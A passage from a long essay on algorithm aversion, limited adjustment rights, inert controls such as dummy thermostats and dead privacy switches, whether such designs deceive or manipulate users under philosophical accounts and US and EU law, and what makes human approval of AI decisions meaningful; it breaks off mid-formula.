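Field studies of lending are more favourable to professional judgement. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, gave a random half of a large group of lenders a slider for adding their own judgement to a computer-generated credit score. When lenders departed from the model's recommended credit line, late payments fell more and sales orders were larger, according to Sutherland (2021), in *Technology is changing lending*. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes another field experiment, in which encouraging loan officers to question an AI's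 recommendations made their decisions fairer and more accurate.

These lending studies don't show whether an adjustment right wins professionals over. The lenders with the slider, for instance, already relied on the credit scores. They do show when a tight limit on adjustments would be costly. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that loan officers add more profit beyond an AI's recommendations when decisions draw on more soft information, such as an impression of the borrower that is hard to put into numbers. A loan officer who has just learned that an applicant lost her biggest customer needs to be able to change the score by far more than two points. Participants who worked with students' test scores, by contrast, knew nothing that the model didn't.

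It is also unclear whether the effect carries over to current AI systems. The original experiments used a simple linear formula, and even the bike model only added up separate effects for weather and time. None of these adoption experiments used a chatbot or an AI agent. A designer can limit users to changing a single number by at most two points, but there is no obvious equivalent for an AI-written legal contract or computer program. Some users may also not need winning over, since most choices in Sele and Chugunova's experiment favoured the model even when participants could not adjust it.

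### A limit of zero

Dietvorst and colleagues didn't test limits below two percentiles, and they accept that a limit of one might attract fewer people. A limit of zero is the same as no right to adjust, if people are told about it honestly, and only 47 percent of people in Study 2 chose the model without that right. The share must therefore fall by about 21 points between a limit of two and a limit of zero. It could fall gradually as the limit tightens, or all at once when the right disappears.

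None of these experiments tested fake control, in which people can enter adjustments but the system ignores them. Gubaydullina and colleagues, who avoided deceiving their own participants, suggest that future research might give users only an illusion of control, so that more people would use the algorithm without making its forecasts worse. In most of these experiments, people chose the model before adjusting anything, so a convincing fake might well attract as many users as a real adjustment right, at least at first.

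But a fake adjustment control would improve the forecasts very little. In the German experiment, the computer's forecasts missed by €13.40 on average when people couldn't change them and by €13.52 when they could, so ignoring the adjustments would have reduced the average error by about 12 cents on a €100 share. Participants also saw the actual price after every forecast, so if the control had been fake, a careful participant might have worked out from her earnings that her adjustments didn't count.

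## Whether it is wrong to hide that a control is inert

A dummy thermostat or a fake slider satisfies people only while they believe it works, so someone has to hide that it does nothing. Some computer scientists defend this kind of deception when it is meant to help the person deceived. Their defence is somewhat persuasive for trivial controls, but it fails for controls that people rely on to protect themselves, such as privacy settings. US authorities have penalised companies whose privacy choices didn't work.

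### Benevolent deception

In *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction* (2013), Adar, Tan and Teevan defined benevolent deception as deception "aimed at benefitting the user as well as the developer". They complained that researchers had worked only on eliminating malicious deception and had ignored the cases where deception helps.

One of Adar's examples comes from the electronic telephone exchanges of the 1960s, which sometimes misrouted calls. The engineers chose to connect these calls to the wrong number. Most callers assumed they had misdialled, hung up and tried again, so they kept believing the system never made mistakes. When Netflix's servers are overloaded, it quietly replaces personal recommendations with a list of popular films, according to Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* A third example is a robot for people recovering the use of an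 arm. A patient who moved his arm 10 degrees yesterday reaches 10 again today, but the robot reports 9. He knows he can do 10, so he tries harder and gets to 11.

The patient gets a stronger arm, but the telephone callers gained little, since they reached a wrong number and were left thinking it was their own fault. The definition can cover both cases because it depends on the designer's aim. An installer who hopes a dummy thermostat will make the user comfortable is practising benevolent deception even if the user stays cold. New York's dead crosswalk buttons don't qualify, because the city left them up to save money. Calling a deception benevolent therefore doesn't settle whether it is acceptable.

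Adar also suggested, in Vice's *If My Smartphone Was Really That Smart It Would Lie To Me*, that deception is probably more acceptable when the interface helps the user reach a goal she chose herself, such as being on time. He thought it would be questionable if a company had decided what kind of person she ought to be. In general, he considers honesty the best policy.

### The defence in four premises

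The case for keeping quiet about an inert control can be set out like this:

1. The control harms nobody.
2. It relieves the people who use it.
3. They would agree to the deception if anyone could ask them.
4. It is permissible to hide the truth from people if doing so harms nobody, helps them, and has their agreement in this hypothetical sense.

It follows that hiding the truth about the control is permissible. Anyone who thinks deception is always wrong, as Kant is usually taken to have thought, will reject the last premise. Most people accept something like it. They don't object to surprise parties, or to a personal trainer who covers the treadmill's display so that a client runs faster than she thought she could. For them, the argument depends on whether inert controls are harmless, bring relief and would have their users' agreement.

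### Harm

Pressing a dead crosswalk button takes a pedestrian about a second. She may lose more time if she learns that most of the buttons are dead and stops pressing them. About one New York button in ten still works, and at those crossings she may get no walk signal until she presses or a car arrives. If failing to press a working button adds a minute to her wait, pressing every button saves her an average of 0.1 × 60 = 6 seconds per crossing for one second of effort, so she ought to keep pressing. Someone who has read that the buttons are all fake probably won't. If the city had removed the dead ones, people could have trusted the rest.

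A dummy thermostat can do harm by stopping complaints, because complaints carry information. They may point to a real fault, as the engineer Dan Int-Hout warned, and an occupant who believes she has fixed the problem herself won't report it. The industrial designer Dieter Rams, whose principles include "good design is honest", objected to dishonesty on similar grounds. He saw it as a shortcut that lets designers win acceptance for a product without the painstaking work of making it good, according to the University of Waterloo's *Is honesty always the best policy in design?*

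People can also be blamed when an inert control does nothing. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *Responsibility and the illusion of control* (2015), a post from a university research project, describes a hypothetical accident in which someone is blamed for pressing the wrong button or failing to press the right one. If the button did nothing, only the people who installed it may know that she is innocent, and they have a reason to keep quiet. The post also describes a hypothetical car that secretly softens its driver's braking. Drivers who thought they were in charge might feel safer and more responsible, which could make them more careful, but they would also be held responsible for decisions they hadn't made.

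The most serious harm comes when people take a risk because they think a control protects them. Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, in *Misplaced Confidences*, tested whether people reveal more about themselves when they feel in control of their information. They invited 132 students to join a campus networking site that was supposedly about to launch and asked them 40 questions, all optional and some very intrusive. About half the students read that the site would publish a profile containing their answers. The rest read that it would publish only half of the profiles, chosen at random.

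Random selection halved the risk that anyone would see a given answer, but it also took the decision about publication away from the students. Despite the lower risk, they answered only 61.5 percent of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8 percent among students who were certain of publication. In a second experiment, with 200 students, those who faced the lottery reported feeling less in control. This suggests that the oddness of a site that publishes profiles by lottery doesn't fully explain the students' caution.

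The second experiment also varied who could read the profiles. Adding faculty members to the audience made students more reluctant to answer intrusive questions when publication was random. It seemed to matter less when publication was certain, and Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein concluded that the feeling of control had distracted students from thinking about their readers. However, for the students who were certain of publication, the article reports a t value of 0.864 with 98 degrees of freedom and a p value of .052, when the p value for those figures should be about .39. The distraction explanation therefore has less support than the main result.

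A third experiment comes closest to a placebo control. Researchers asked 134 people ten yes-or-no questions about behaviour such as stealing, lying and taking drugs. One group read that answering a question gave permission to publish the answer. Other groups gave permission by ticking a box, either once for the whole survey or separately for each question. The boxes added very little protection, because anyone could keep a secret by leaving the question blank. Yet the share of answers that people gave and allowed the researchers to publish was about 25 percentage points higher with a single box than with none, and 36 points higher with a box for each question. In a further group, everyone who had the chance also agreed to publish their gender, age and country of birth, which made them much easier to identify.

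These boxes did work, so the experiment didn't test an inert privacy switch. The participants were mostly students answering a short survey, and Brandimarte and colleagues accept that there is no objective standard for how much disclosure is too much. Still, people decide what to reveal based on what they believe about their settings. A convincing but inert switch should encourage disclosure as much as a working one would, while leaving people exposed. This is enough to refute the general claim that inert controls are harmless, though it is no evidence that an inert crosswalk button does harm.

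### Relief and discovery

There is fair evidence that inert controls relieve people under stress, but weak evidence that inert feed settings relieve their users. Even where the relief is real, a working control might provide it without deception, as with the unused button in the noise experiments.

Relief based on a false belief also lasts only until people find out, and discovery can damage their trust in other controls. Hsu and colleagues warn of a "nocebo effect", in which people expect so little of settings that even the working ones stop satisfying them. They see possible signs of it already in users who believe that online tracking is inevitable, or that they still see personalised advertisements after turning them off. These beliefs don't prove that there is a nocebo effect, because they may come from watching what companies do, and they may be correct.

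Research on self-driving cars suggests that low trust can make an honest signal less useful. Liu, Sun and Tian (2025), in *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?*, studied displays on the outside of a car that tell other drivers what it intends to do. If a human driver is waiting to turn left across its path, the car could announce that it will go first but then give way, which might prevent both from moving at once. In a model calibrated on real traffic, a successful false message improved safety in 40 of 484 cases, or 8.3 percent. But in a driving simulator, using the display made encounters less efficient when people had little trust in it. The benefit of each false message therefore has to be weighed against the possibility that it makes every later message less useful. A building manager with one dummy thermostat and fifty working ones faces the same tradeoff on a smaller scale.

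### Would people agree?

Some people are willing to be deceived for their own good. Hsu and colleagues cite a 2013 survey in which 76 percent of respondents found a placebo treatment acceptable if the doctor was certain it would help, while about 21 percent thought placebos were never acceptable. An installer of dummy thermostats cannot be that certain they will help. A doctor can also find out what a patient thinks of placebos, but a fake setting deceives every user, including those who would have refused.

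Hsu and colleagues argue that fake settings on social media are rarely ethical because users want different things. A popularity slider that shuffles posts at random might not harm someone browsing cute photos, but it will misinform someone using it to learn which news stories are widely read, even if she enjoys the feed.

They allow exceptions. A platform might ignore requests to "see more like this" from a user with an eating disorder who keeps searching for dieting videos. It might also tell someone who has spent hours on upsetting posts that there is nothing new to see. They think such users would endorse the deception to protect their health. That is possible, but the user with the eating disorder has just asked for the opposite, so the platform needs better evidence of her wishes than its own opinion of what is good for her. It could also be honest and tell her that it won't recommend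 more of those videos.

The case for hypothetical consent is stronger for a bus stop in Düsseldorf where no bus ever stops. It stands just outside a centre for old people and has a bench and an official-looking sign. Pacific Standard describes how patients with dementia who set off for a home they remember sit there to wait, until someone gently invites them back inside. Without the stop, they might wander into the city and the police might have to search for them. Explaining the truth may not help someone who will soon forget it. Office workers and phone users can understand and remember an explanation, so there is much less excuse for guessing whether they would consent.

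The obvious objection to asking people is that it would reveal the secret. Casey Johnston, a writer discussed in Vice, is always late and wanted Google Maps to exaggerate her travel times. Adar pointed out that she would have to request the feature, so she would know about the lie, though she might choose to play along.

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if announcing the principle behind it would defeat its purpose. Philosophers call this the publicity test. A policy can pass it even if individual uses stay secret. For example, a city can announce that some of its police cars are unmarked without saying which ones, and drivers may well approve. Johnston's lying map passes too, because she can agree to the policy without knowing how many minutes it adds to each trip.

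A policy of installing dummy thermostats would probably fail if it were made public. If a building's owner announced that some of the thermostats were fake, the occupants would start testing theirs and ask why the owner hadn't spent the money on heating. Needing secrecy isn't always proof of wrongdoing, as a surprise party shows. But the host plans to reveal the secret within hours and expects the guest to be pleased. Vaughn Langless's dummy thermostat had been in place for some 16 years when he described it to a trade paper, and he mentioned no plan to tell the staff.

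### What medicine permits

Doctors have argued about this for much longer than designers have. Doctors know far more than their patients, which makes it easy to deceive them and damaging if they find out. According to the American Medical Association's code of ethics, giving a placebo without the patient's knowledge may undermine trust and cause medical harm. Under the code, physicians may use placebos only if they get the patient's cooperation and general consent.

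In 2006 the association's ethics council proposed requiring patients' knowledge and cooperation. Some members objected that this "would nullify the placebo effect", according to Relias Media's *Placebo therapy without patient consent unethical*, and the proposal went back for revision. The code now addresses the objection by allowing general consent. A patient may agree that some of her pills will be placebos without learning which ones or when, and the placebo may still work. This passes the publicity test for the same reason as the unmarked police car.

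Under the code, physicians also should not give a placebo merely to quiet a difficult patient, because that puts the physician's convenience above the patient's welfare. The code recommends reassurance and encouragement instead. Many of the dummy thermostats that installers described would break this rule, since they went to people who complained a lot.

Some placebos work even when patients know what they are taking. In *Placebos without Deception* (2010), Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues gave inert pills to people with irritable bowel syndrome and told them so. After three weeks, 59 percent reported adequate relief, compared with 35 percent of patients who got no pills. The trial had only 80 patients, who rated their own symptoms after the researchers had told them that placebos often help. Conditioning may also play a part. Hsu and colleagues mention research in which patients repeatedly took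 an immune-suppressing drug with a distinctive drink. The drink alone later had some of the drug's effect, though the patients knew it was inert.

An openly inert button is less promising than an openly inert pill. A patient can know that a pill contains no medicine and still believe that taking it will make her feel better, but a person who knows that a thermostat is disconnected has no reason to expect a warmer room. Nor can she rely on a button she knows is dead to stop a noise. She might still enjoy pressing it, but the swap button in the slider experiment suggests that this pleasure matters little. Openness is more promising when people want recognition, as the students who knew their say came too late apparently did.

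Often there is also an honest replacement that does something useful, such as New York's accessible signals for blind pedestrians.

### Consumer law

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the general ban on deceptive business practices. It calls a practice, including an omission, deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, and it presumes that explicit claims are material. The label "don't share my data" on a switch is an explicit claim, so the switch would very probably be deceptive if it did nothing.

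Hsu and colleagues argue that their slider experiments help to show that users' expectations are material, because they influenced how people judged a feed. This argument is weak when the setting hardly affected satisfaction. Regulators don't need it to act against a privacy switch that does nothing, since people clearly care who gets their data.

The largest penalty involved Facebook, which agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion, partly over its "Friends Only" setting. Users could limit their information to friends, but Facebook still passed it to outside apps that those friends used. The setting did keep strangers from seeing posts, but it was inert against the apps, which most users had no reason to suspect.

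California brought two cases in 2025 over choices that failed more completely. In July, the health website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million. The state's attorney general alleged that it kept sharing readers' data with advertisers after they had opted out, including the titles of articles that suggested a diagnosis, and that its cookie banner didn't turn off tracking cookies. In May, the state's privacy agency fined the clothing company Todd Snyder $345,178, partly because its opt-out hadn't worked for 40 days. The company had used another firm's privacy software, but the agency held it responsible for checking that the software worked. Both cases rested largely on California's privacy law, under which a broken opt-out can be a violation even if no one intended to mislead.

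Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. A feed slider that secretly shuffles posts looks like a clear example. However, the article doesn't apply to practices already covered by the EU's data protection law or its rules on unfair commercial practices, so a privacy switch that does nothing would mostly fall under those. The European Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was partly for deceptive design, but it concerned a paid "verified" badge, not a control.

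### The crosswalk button and the privacy switch

Inert controls differ in what people do because they believe in them, and in how much people lose if they are wrong. A pedestrian who presses a dead crossing button waits for the light, as she would have done anyway. She loses a second, she can find out the truth by not pressing, and the city makes no money from her mistake. A reader who uses an inert setting to turn off tracking on a health website may, because she trusts it, look up an illness she has told nobody about. She can't see where the information goes or get it back, and the company earns more if she is mistaken.

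Judging these cases by intent would give a different order of blame. Langless deceived his staff on purpose, while a broken opt-out may be a software fault that nobody noticed. He is more open to the charge of dishonesty, but the fault can do far more damage. A company that never tests its privacy switch can't excuse itself by saying it didn't mean to deceive anyone, because it invited people to rely on the switch.

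The remedies also differ. New York could have dealt with most of the dishonesty by taking down the signs that told people to push the buttons, even if it couldn't afford to remove the buttons. A company with a dead privacy switch has to repair it and tell the people who used it, since they may want to delete what they shared or ask others to delete it.

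## Whether an honest but slight control can manipulate

A company that tells people exactly how far they may adjust an algorithm's forecast might still be manipulating them, even though it isn't deceiving them about their control. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Nearly all of them would say a designer isn't manipulating users if she is open about both the limit and her reason for letting them adjust the forecast, but they disagree about a designer who discloses only the limit. The European Union's ban on manipulative AI probably covers neither designer, because it applies only where significant harm is likely.

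### Four accounts of manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives a person good reasons, and from coercion, which forces her to comply. Manipulative tactics include guilt trips, nagging, exaggeration and making someone doubt her own judgement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). These tactics vary so much that some philosophers doubt whether one definition can cover them all.

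Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the person influenced isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. If a forecasting program openly lets a manager change its figures within a stated limit, and she accepts the program for that reason, she knows why she accepted it. But she may not know that the designer added this option to win her over. For some philosophers, a hidden intention is enough to make influence manipulative. Radim Belohrad, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. On his view, a designer who tells the manager "we value your expertise" but only wants her to stop objecting would be manipulating her.

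Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares a manipulator to someone adjusting another person's psychological levers, which are belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant to the decision, desires should match what the person thinks she has most reason to do, and emotions should fit the situation. Manipulating someone means trying to move a lever away from its ideal. What counts as ideal depends on the influencer's own view, just as lying depends on what the speaker believes. Someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat isn't lying, and for the same reason Noggle thinks a sincere advertiser isn't manipulating anyone.

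On Noggle's account, a well-meaning designer may not be manipulating users. Suppose she believes that people distrust an algorithm more than its record justifies, and lets them adjust its forecasts to raise their trust to the proper level. The right to adjust is no evidence that the algorithm is accurate, so offering it isn't rational persuasion. But she is trying to move people towards the ideal, which Noggle calls non-rational counselling and compares to behaviour therapy. He is stricter about omissions, such as when a charity collects for a good cause without mentioning how much of the money pays its administrators. A designer acts much like that charity if she knows that adjustments usually make forecasts worse and hides this to make users overrate the right.

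Some manipulators use only good reasons. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes a man who plans to tell a woman an outrageous lie in two months' time. To win her trust, he spends the two months giving her sensible advice and sound arguments. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Everything he persuaded her of was well founded, yet if she later read his journal, she could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating her. According to Gorin, this is because manipulators care whether a reason works on someone, not whether it justifies what she does.

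In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk builds a definition on a similar idea. A person acts manipulatively if she uses some method to get someone to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether the method reveals to him any reasons he has for it. Klenk first called this careless influence. *Rethinking Manipulation* explains that he now speaks of indifference, because "careless" suggested lazy people instead of clever schemers. Under this definition, whether a designer acts manipulatively in offering an adjustment right depends on how she chose it. If she tried ten features and kept the one that raised uptake most, and would have kept it whatever it showed people about their reasons, she acted manipulatively, even if her intentions were good. Klenk applies the definition to officials who arrange options so that people make healthier choices, since they care about people's reasons but pick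 their methods for effectiveness. However, he doesn't treat manipulation as wrong by definition, and he suspects that parents of young children are often justified in it.

The fourth account treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced she needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms with him. An adjustment right is almost the opposite, since it is a concession and penalises nobody. An employer may put heavy pressure on staff to use an algorithm, but that pressure comes from the demand to use it. The right could still be manipulative, because most philosophers who describe manipulative pressure accept that manipulation can take other forms.

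The choice between these accounts matters most when people know how they are being influenced. Klenk imagines Zaire, an expert in online advertising who doesn't plan to have children. As her 30th birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly how the advertisers are targeting her and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision. If she is being manipulated, then manipulation doesn't have to be hidden, and an adjustment right can be manipulative even when its limit is stated. Klenk also objects that the hidden-influence account makes manipulation depend too much on the victim. On that account, a car salesman who plays on a customer's pride would no longer be manipulating him once the customer noticed, even if the salesman kept doing the same thing.

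### The charge against adjustment rights

Nobody seems to have argued at length that remedies for algorithm aversion are manipulative. The closest thing is a blog post from an investment firm, and it recommends the remedy. IASG suggests that managers can overcome algorithm aversion by means of another bias, the illusion of control: "Fight the bias with a bias." The post offers no evidence that users are under an illusion. If they are, though, someone could object to the remedy as follows:

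1. The designer offers the right because it raises adoption, not because it improves decisions.
2. Users take the right as a sign that their judgement matters.
3. They adopt the algorithm because they believe this.
4. The belief is false, and the designer exploits it.
5. Exploiting a false belief to secure someone's choice is manipulation.

It follows that offering the right is manipulation, even if the designer states the limit truthfully.

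### The designer's motive

The researchers who developed the remedy have been frank about their motive. Cade Massey told Knowledge at Wharton that some of the early ideas came from taking hiring models to companies that preferred to rely on intuition. He and his colleagues wanted organisations to use more models and needed to know how to break down resistance to them. His advice to give people as little control as they would accept served the same aim.

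These remarks only partly support the first premise. Joseph Simmons said in the same interview that getting people to follow an algorithm 99 percent of the time "massively improves their judgments". He and Massey wanted better decisions and sought adoption as a way to get them. The premise is true of them only if it means that they didn't expect the adjustments themselves to help. Even in that sense, it is false of a bank that lets loan officers change a score because they have information about borrowers that the model lacks.

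A designer can be asked why she set a limit at two percent, even if she replies that she had to choose some limit and that every choice would have affected uptake. People defend nudges, subtle changes in how options appear, on the similar ground that a cafeteria has to put something at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters this with the example of a man on a crowded subway train who can't avoid bumping into people, but uses the crush to push a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes. He still has to answer for that push, even though some bumping was inevitable.

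### What users believe

The second premise is vague, because "my judgement matters" can mean several things. A user might think that her changes will make the forecasts more accurate, or only that they will change the forecasts slightly, which is true, or that the company respects her opinion. Participants in the main experiments knew the exact limit, so few of them can have expected their changes to make a large difference. But the premise is a guess, because nobody asked them what they took the offer to mean.

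If the belief concerns accuracy, some evidence counts against the third premise. People who think their changes improve the forecasts should prefer a limit of ten percentiles to a limit of two, yet the two limits attracted almost the same share of participants. Dietvorst and colleagues infer that people wanted some control over the result rather than more control. The evidence isn't decisive, because each participant saw only one limit and may not have thought much about its size without another to compare it with.

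Users may also value having a say for its own sake, as many people value the right to decide. *Beyond algorithm aversion* describes handing a decision to an algorithm as trading control for a better outcome. A right to make adjustments lets a user keep a little control, which makes the trade better from her point of view. She can accept it without believing anything false. Similarly, someone who buys a fountain pen because she enjoys writing with one isn't deceived, even if a ballpoint would work just as well.

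The charge of manipulation is more plausible if users come to believe that the company respects their opinion. A tiny right can express as much respect as a large one, which would help explain why the size of the limit made so little difference. The belief could well be false, since a company that would give its staff no say if it could get away with it doesn't think much of their judgement, whatever it tells them about the limit. But a company can respect its managers and still think a formula forecasts coat sales better than they do. The charge therefore fits much better when a company presents the right as a tribute to its staff's expertise than when it simply states the rule.

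### Exploiting a belief

A designer can exploit a false belief without having created it. In another of Gorin's examples, Jacques is convinced that life without God would be meaningless and not worth living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, gives him the best arguments that God doesn't exist, and Jacques takes his own life. James uses sound reasoning and doesn't interfere with Jacques's ability to think, but he takes advantage of a conviction Jacques already held.

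Massey told Knowledge at Wharton that people think humans can improve over time while a model stays relatively fixed, though neither is necessarily true. A manager might therefore accept a forecasting program because she expects to get better at correcting it. If the designer knows this, thinks she is wrong and counts on her not finding out, the fourth premise is true of him. A designer who doesn't know what users believe isn't exploiting their beliefs, though he may still be indifferent to their reasons in Klenk's sense.

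The accounts disagree most about the fifth premise. The example of James and Jacques supports it, but James also wants his cousin dead, which may explain much of the reaction to the case. For Noggle, manipulating someone means trying to move her further from the ideal than she already is. A designer who leaves a user's mistaken belief alone while steering her towards better forecasts doesn't obviously do that, but he does if he deliberately withholds a fact that would have corrected her. So a defender of the fifth premise has to say more about what exploiting a belief involves, and whether staying silent counts as exploiting it.

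### Whether the benefit excuses it

People who adopt an accurate algorithm usually end up with better forecasts, and in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues they also earned more. This doesn't settle whether someone manipulated them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers, if any, think manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. Many think it is always wrong to some extent but that other considerations can outweigh this. For example, a friend who manipulates a woman out of going back to an abusive partner probably does the right thing on balance, but an honest way of helping her would have been better.

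Gorin thinks some manipulation isn't wrong even to that extent. His example is a severely depressed patient who can't bring herself to make the decision she would endorse on reflection. Her doctor describes the treatment in whatever terms will get her to make that decision. Gorin excuses the doctor for two reasons: the patient isn't responding properly to reasons, and her own values support the decision. A manager who wants accurate forecasts meets the second condition but doesn't clearly meet the first, since she can read a table of the algorithm's errors and draw her own conclusions. Some people who reject a better forecaster after watching it make a mistake may be overreacting, but they can still listen to reasons.

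Another common view is that manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy, a person's ability to govern her own choices. Sarah Buss disputes this, arguing that a manipulated person still makes her own choice. Klenk and Hancock (2019) argue in *Autonomy and Online Manipulation* that researchers must test whether manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy rather than assume it does.

Researchers could run part of such a test by repeating the student-forecasting experiment with an extra group. This group would read that the right to adjust forecasts exists because it makes people more willing to use the model, and that adjustments often make forecasts worse. In the original experiment, a right to adjust forecasts by up to two percentiles raised the share choosing the model from 47 to 68 percent. If 68 percent of the extra group still chose it, the right's effect didn't depend on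 people's ignorance. If only 60 percent did, 8 of the 21 points would have depended on something people didn't know. Learning that adjustments often reduce accuracy could itself change people's choices, so a careful experiment would disclose the motive and the effect on accuracy to separate groups.

### Four ways to offer the same right

The accounts diverge most clearly when the control stays the same and the designer's honesty or purpose changes. Take the manager who orders coats, and suppose her own forecasts miss by 60 coats on average while a program's miss by 40. She may change each order of about 500 by up to 2 percent, or 10 coats. Even if every change went the wrong way, her average error would be 50 coats, still better than her own forecasts. The company that makes the program could offer her the right in several ways:

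- **Limit and motive disclosed.** The company states the limit and adds that it allows changes because managers are more willing to use the program that way.
- **Limit disclosed, motive hidden.** It states the limit and says nothing about why it offers the right.
- **Limit overstated.** It tells her that she can change orders by up to 20 percent, but the program ignores anything beyond 2 percent.
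- **Adoption at her expense.** It states the limit and publishes the program's error rate, but this time the program misses by 60 coats and she misses by 40. The company earns a fee on every order and counts on the adjustment right to win her over anyway. The best possible changes would only bring the program's average error down to 50.

| Version | Hidden influence | Faulty mental state | Indifference to reasons | Pressure |
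|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit and motive disclosed | No | No | Usually not | No |
| Limit disclosed, motive hidden | Only if she couldn't easily guess the motive | Only if the company wants her to overrate her say | Yes, if the company chose the right only because it works | No |
| Limit overstated | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adoption at her expense | No | Yes | Yes | No |

A company that discloses everything could still count as manipulative on the indifference account. It might disclose its motive only because its tests showed that frankness increases sales, much as the man in Gorin's example gave good advice only to win trust. But the manager would still have everything she needed to decide for herself, so it is hard to see what she could complain about.

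The second version is probably the most common, since companies rarely explain why a feature exists. Judging it also requires the most knowledge of what the designer was thinking. Most managers could guess that a software company adds features to make its product more attractive, so that influence is hardly hidden from them. They are less likely to guess that the company set a tight limit because it expects their changes to do harm. If the company leaves out this reason so that managers will overvalue their say, the omission is manipulation under Noggle's account.

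Overstating the limit is deception about a control, and it counts as manipulation on three of the four accounts. It doesn't on the pressure account, but this shows only that the pressure account doesn't cover every form of manipulation.

The last version is the hardest for the hidden-influence account, because the company hides nothing. Klenk discusses a similar case of Gorin's, in which an employee openly tempts a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to drink so that she will miss out on a promotion. If manipulation must be hidden, the employee is not manipulating her. On Noggle's account, this is manipulation by temptation, and so is the company's offer, because the company is trying to make the manager want something it believes she has good reason to refuse. On either account, the company is profiting from a choice it expects to leave the manager worse off.

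There may be no designer whose motive anyone could examine. A company might let software test many limits on different users and keep whichever one gets the most people to adopt the program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several possible responses to such systems, including saying that manipulation doesn't require intent, or blaming the designer for not taking enough care to prevent manipulative results. The second seems better suited to adjustment rights, because somebody chose to optimise for adoption and could have measured whether users understood what they were getting.

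### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use certain techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission published guidelines on it two days later, which Radel-Cormann, of the European Audiovisual Observatory, notes are not binding. As the law firm DLA Piper (2025) sets them out, the conditions are that the system:

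- uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- has the aim or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour;
- does so by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision, so that she makes one she wouldn't otherwise have made; and
- is reasonably likely to cause her or someone else significant harm as a result.

The Commission's original draft of the ban covered only subliminal techniques, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The final text added manipulative and deceptive techniques, and it covers systems that distort behaviour even if nobody intended it. DLA Piper reads the guidelines as requiring no human intent to deceive. Software that found the most persuasive limit by trial and error could therefore fall under the ban, even though some philosophers would hesitate to call it manipulative.

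An honest adjustment right would still be very unlikely to meet all the conditions. It does lead some people to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. But if they know the limit and the model's average error, it is hard to argue that the right appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision. Using a more accurate forecast also doesn't usually harm anyone significantly.

The harm condition exempts much more than honest designs from the ban. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that the guidelines' examples of systems unlikely to cause significant harm include some that use subliminal techniques to encourage healthy choices, such as giving up smoking. If subliminal influence can escape the ban when it is harmless, a forecasting program that deceives users about a limit and leaves a shop with a few unsold coats probably can too.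 The company might still be breaking other laws against deceiving its customers.

The ban in Article 5(1)(a) could matter where a bad decision is dangerous or ruinous. Suppose a company sells doctors a program for setting drug doses, knows that it is often wrong, and falsely tells them that they can override any dose. Doctors who trusted the override might adopt a program they would otherwise have refused, and patients could be seriously hurt. If the company had truthfully described a limit of two percent, the control would be much harder to attack under the ban, even if the program were just as bad, because the doctors would know how little they could correct. Their complaint would then be about the program's safety, which other rules would have to address.

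## What makes human approval real or nominal

An AI system may need a person's approval for everything it does and still do exactly what it would have done without her. The approver can formally stop any decision, but she oversees the system only if she can tell its good recommendations from its bad ones and is free to refuse the bad ones. European and British law both reject approval that is only a formality, but their tests deal mostly with the approver's authority and training, and none specifies how much time she needs.

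### Gates and switches

Engineers and lawyers often describe a person who supervises an automated process as "in the loop" or "on the loop", but they don't agree on what either phrase means. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish the two by what happens if she does nothing. She is in the loop if the system produces no decision, and on the loop if it goes ahead but she could have prevented or changed the result. They compare a person in the loop to a gate and a person on the loop to a switch.

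Approval and veto are adjacent levels on a well-known scale of automation. At level 5 the computer acts only if a person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless she vetoes the action within a limited time. If she doesn't respond, the computer acts only at level 6.

One person can be both a gate and a switch. In an example from Baum and Laux, a self-driving car needs the driver's confirmation before it changes lanes, which makes her a gate, but it picks its own route unless she overrides it, which makes her a switch. Emergency braking happens too fast for her to be either, but she can influence it beforehand if the car lets her adjust how readily it brakes. Baum and Laux think such advance limits may still work for AI agents that act too fast, and on too large a scale, for anyone to correct them as they go.

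### A gate that stops nothing

A clerk who must sign each recommendation before it takes effect has complete control over it by the contingency measure, even if she signs every one unread, because it takes effect if she signs and doesn't if she refuses (ΔP = 1). But she provides no oversight, because whether she signs doesn't depend on whether the recommendation is right.

A similar subtraction can express this:

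discrimination = P(refuses | recommendation wrong) − P(refuses | recommendation right)

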